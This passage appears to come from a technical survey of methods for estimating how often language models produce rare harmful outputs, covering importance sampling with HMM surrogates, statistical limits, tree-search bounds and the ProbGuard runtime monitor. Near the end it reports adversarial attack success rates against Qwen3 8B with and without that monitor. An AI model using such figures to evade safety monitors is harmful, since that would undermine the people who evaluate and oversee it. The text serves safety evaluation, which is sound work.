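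The estimate is unbiased, or right on average over repeated runs, as long as the surrogate gives a positive probability to every harmful text that the language model can write. If the surrogate ruled out the first text, the estimate would settle at 0.001 and nothing in the samples would reveal the mistake. This can easily happen with an HMM, because maximum likelihood gives any token missing from the training text an emission probability of zero in every state. The HMM therefore needs smoothing to keep all tokens possible. The event can also leave out harmful texts. If a judge decides what is harmful but the HMM samples only texts that contain a listed word, the estimate misses every harmful text that contains none of those words.

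### How many samples the correction needs

When the two distributions differ a lot, most samples get tiny weights and a few rare ones get enormous weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of a KL divergence. For the probability of a rare event, the divergence runs from the true distribution conditioned on the event to the sampling distribution:

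n ≈ exp( KL( p(· | prompt, harm) ‖ sampling distribution ) )

The rule gives about 25 samples at 3.2 nats and about 10^14 at 32 nats. It is accurate when the logarithm of the weight varies little between harmful texts. In that case, substantially fewer samples than the rule gives are not enough, and substantially more are.

The same rule covers direct sampling from the language model, for which the divergence is ln(1/p(harm)) and the number of samples is 1/p(harm). For a one-in-a-million event, the divergence is 13.8 nats, so importance sampling needs fewer samples only if the surrogate's harmful texts are closer than that to the language model's. A lemma in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) implies that conditioning the surrogate on harm lowers the divergence by exactly ln(1/q(harm)), which saves all the samples that would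 have been harmless.

The overall gap between the two models doesn't show how large this divergence is, since rare harmful answers barely affect the overall gap.

Losing the prompt raises the cost when the prompt determines what a harmful answer would contain. Suppose the surrogate would otherwise be within 3.2 nats, and that all possible topics or numbers are equally common in its harmful texts:

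| What the surrogate doesn't know from the prompt | KL divergence in nats | Samples needed | Direct sampling is cheaper if harm is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 3.2 | 25 | 4% |
| which of 1,000 topics the answer is about | 10.1 | 25,000 | 0.004% |
| a six-digit number that the answer must repeat | 17.0 | 25 million | 1 in 25 million |

Each bit of information lost about the harmful answer doubles the number of samples needed. Setting the surrogate's belief from the transformer's activations, as in LTLA, would recover some of these bits. But with 4,096 states, this could at best reduce the factor of a million in the last row to about 240.

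However, importance sampling removes the averaging error without needing more samples when a prompt changes how likely harm is but not what the harmful answers look like. If such a prompt makes harm a thousand times as likely, the surrogate's own estimate is a thousand times too low, but the ratios p/q are a thousand times higher and the errors cancel.

With a gap of nearly 100 nats, an HMM would be useless as the only source of samples. A more promising approach is to sample from the language model and use the HMM only to steer it towards the event, as in guided decoding. The language model then supplies the details from the prompt, and the weights still correct for the HMM's errors.

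### When the estimate looks stable but is wrong

Suppose half of the language model's harmful answers to a prompt are general abuse and the other half refer to details in the prompt. The HMM conditioned on harm matches the general abuse perfectly but writes an answer that refers to those details only once in a billion samples. The KL divergence is about 9.7 nats, which suggests that 16,000 samples should be enough, but those samples would almost certainly all be general abuse. They would all have the same weight, so the estimate would show no scatter even though it was exactly half the true value.

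The rule fails here because the two kinds of answer have such different weights. According to Beh and colleagues, the estimate becomes accurate exactly when the number of samples is large compared with the weight, relative to the true risk, of almost any harmful answer drawn from the language model. In the example, half of these answers have a weight of 500 million, so the estimate needs billions of samples.

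Evaluators often check whether an importance-sampling estimate has converged by computing its variance from the samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unreliable. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimate will very probably have passed the check, even if the problem requires far more samples. They suggest checking instead how much of the total weight the largest sample contributes. They also give a counterexample to this second check, and the example above would pass it too, because all its weights are equal.

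Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit on the true value with 95% confidence, however poor the surrogate is. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true value. The limit remains valid if the surrogate misses some harmful texts, since this only makes the estimate smaller. There is no corresponding upper limit, because the surrogate may have missed almost all the harm.

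### Upper limits from plain sampling

The simplest guarantee comes from sampling the language model with its real prompt. Clopper–Pearson limits, introduced in 1934, convert the number of harmful answers in a sample into limits on the true probability. If there are none among n answers, the 95% upper limit u is the probability at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

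When none of n answers is harmful, the one-sided limit u is roughly 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 answers. Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million answers with no harmful ones. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which reserves half of the 5% for the lower limit and gives 0.37% for 1,000 answers.

The guarantee covers one prompt, one definition of harm and one set of sampling settings. It also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so an evaluator who tests 1,000 prompts separately could get a wrong limit for about 50 of them. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 limits at once, the evaluator would have to raise each from 0.3% to about 1%.

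Samples from a surrogate cannot safely replace these plain samples. If the real model gives a group of harmful answers with a total probability of 0.1%, and the surrogate almost never produces them, a test with 1,000 plain samples has a 37% chance of missing them. Adding a million samples from the surrogate would barely change that. Lowering the upper limit requires either more plain samples or proof that no such group exists.

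### Bounds from searching the model's answers

Nazeri and colleagues compute lower bounds on the risk that hold with certainty. Like bounded continuation analysis, their method explores part of the tree of possible answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful beginnings it finds, so the total cannot exceed the true risk.

Their search favours branches that are probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less harm, but the bound remains true. With a budget of only 1,000 generated tokens per test, they obtained the following results, here for the model's unmodified probabilities restricted to the 20 most likely tokens at each step:

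| Model | Request | Lower bound from the search | Upper limit from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | ingredients of an explosive, for a peaceful purpose | 0.00000000000003 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ingredients of an explosive | 0.0000004 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0.00000004 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ways to rob a bank | 0.00000002 | 0.119 |

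Plain sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit was zero in every case. However, the upper limits imply that 1,000 tokens were enough for only 11 to 69 complete answers. The bounds are also wide. In the second row, the true probability could be anywhere between 0.0000004 and 0.052, a factor of more than 100,000. In the first three rows, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list, so these bounds apply to how often those terms appear, not to how useful the answers are.

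A surrogate HMM conditioned on harm could help with such a search by proposing texts. The language model's probabilities for the distinct texts found this way would add up to a valid lower bound, without any assumption about the gap between the two models.

A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER*. Their method gives both a lower and an upper bound on the risk. It also explores the tree of answers, but it tracks all the probability, including the part it has not yet explored. If, among the complete answers it has checked, harmless ones account for 90% of the probability and harmful ones for 2%, the remaining 8% could be either, so the risk is between 2% and 10%. Both bounds are certain no matter when the evaluator stops.

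At each step, the method picks the most probable unfinished or unchecked answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method can examine everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the language model. They tested it on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxicity, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling-based method did. They also sampled prompts from a set of adversarial contexts and concluded, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task at least 42% of the set was risky. This is a statistical guarantee about the set, based on bounds that hold with certainty for the individual prompts.

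Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder than proving it risky. To show that the probability of harm is below one in a million, the search must leave less than one millionth of the probability unexplored. If a model's uncertainty averages 1 nat per token, a typical 32-token answer has a probability of about 10^-14, so covering most of the probability takes roughly 10^14 answers. The method is better suited to prompts that the model nearly always answers in the same few ways, such as with a standard refusal.

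### Estimates that keep the prompt

Most practical methods for estimating very small probabilities do not guarantee a bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling with altered versions of the language model that are more likely to give harmful answers. These versions receive the same prompt as the original, so their harmful answers can fit the request, which an HMM's often cannot.

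If the altered model differs too much from the original, its samples will have very uneven weights. To prevent this, the method can blend the two models' predictions or return to the original model after the first few tokens. Blending also keeps every answer the original can write possible. The method uses a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that bring its sampling distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the original model conditioned on harm, then applies those settings to all requests.

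The test covered five models and the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always wrote its most probable token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when 10,000 plain samples were drawn per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27.1%. Importance sampling mostly agreed with the plain sampling results while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

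These estimates are not bounds, and plain sampling can check only the larger ones. If 10 of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's risk at 5 · 10^-12, but an estimate this low could mean that the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

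*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than from a separate distribution. The method starts many answers and pauses them at several checkpoints. It then copies some of the unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate.

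For example, 1,000 unfinished answers each start with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look likely to become harmful. The method replaces those ten, whose total weight is 0.01, with 500 copies with a weight of 0.00002 each. It keeps 500 of the others with a weight of 0.00198 each. All 1,000 then continue separately. If five of the copies end up harmful and nothing else does, the estimated risk is their total weight, 0.0001.

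Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever rule sorts the answers, although a bad rule makes it less precise. They sort by signals from the language model's activations. An HMM's estimates of harm could be used instead, and an HMM that ignored the prompt would then make the estimate less precise but not biased. The samples also remain valid if the evaluator later changes the definition of harm. Importance sampling can fail in that case, because the altered model may rarely write the newly defined kind of harmful answer.

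All these methods run the language model many times for each prompt, which is too slow for monitoring an answer while the model writes it. *ProbGuard* trains a second language model to predict the risk directly from the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step so far, with their probabilities. The training data were unfinished answers, 5 to 15 tokens long, to 3,000 harmful requests. For each unfinished answer, the training target was the share of 16 completions that were unsafe.

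The evaluation measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the share of unsafe completions. After ten tokens, the score ranged from 0.004 to 0.069 across three models and three sets of prompts. On one set with Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and the best of 13 other methods scored 0.115. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because only ProbGuard was trained to predict this share. But it also predicted well after only five tokens, scoring 0.017, when an HMM without the prompt would have had little information. When ProbGuard could stop answers after ten tokens, each of six attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, compared with 24% to 62% without a defence.

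ProbGuard's predictions come with no guarantee, and these tests provide little evidence about rare harm. If the true risk is 0.1%, all 16 completions are safe 98% of the time. The Brier score also barely penalizes missing such risks, since predicting zero for a risk of one in 10,000 adds only 0.00000001 to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a family of scoring rules designed for probabilities this small.
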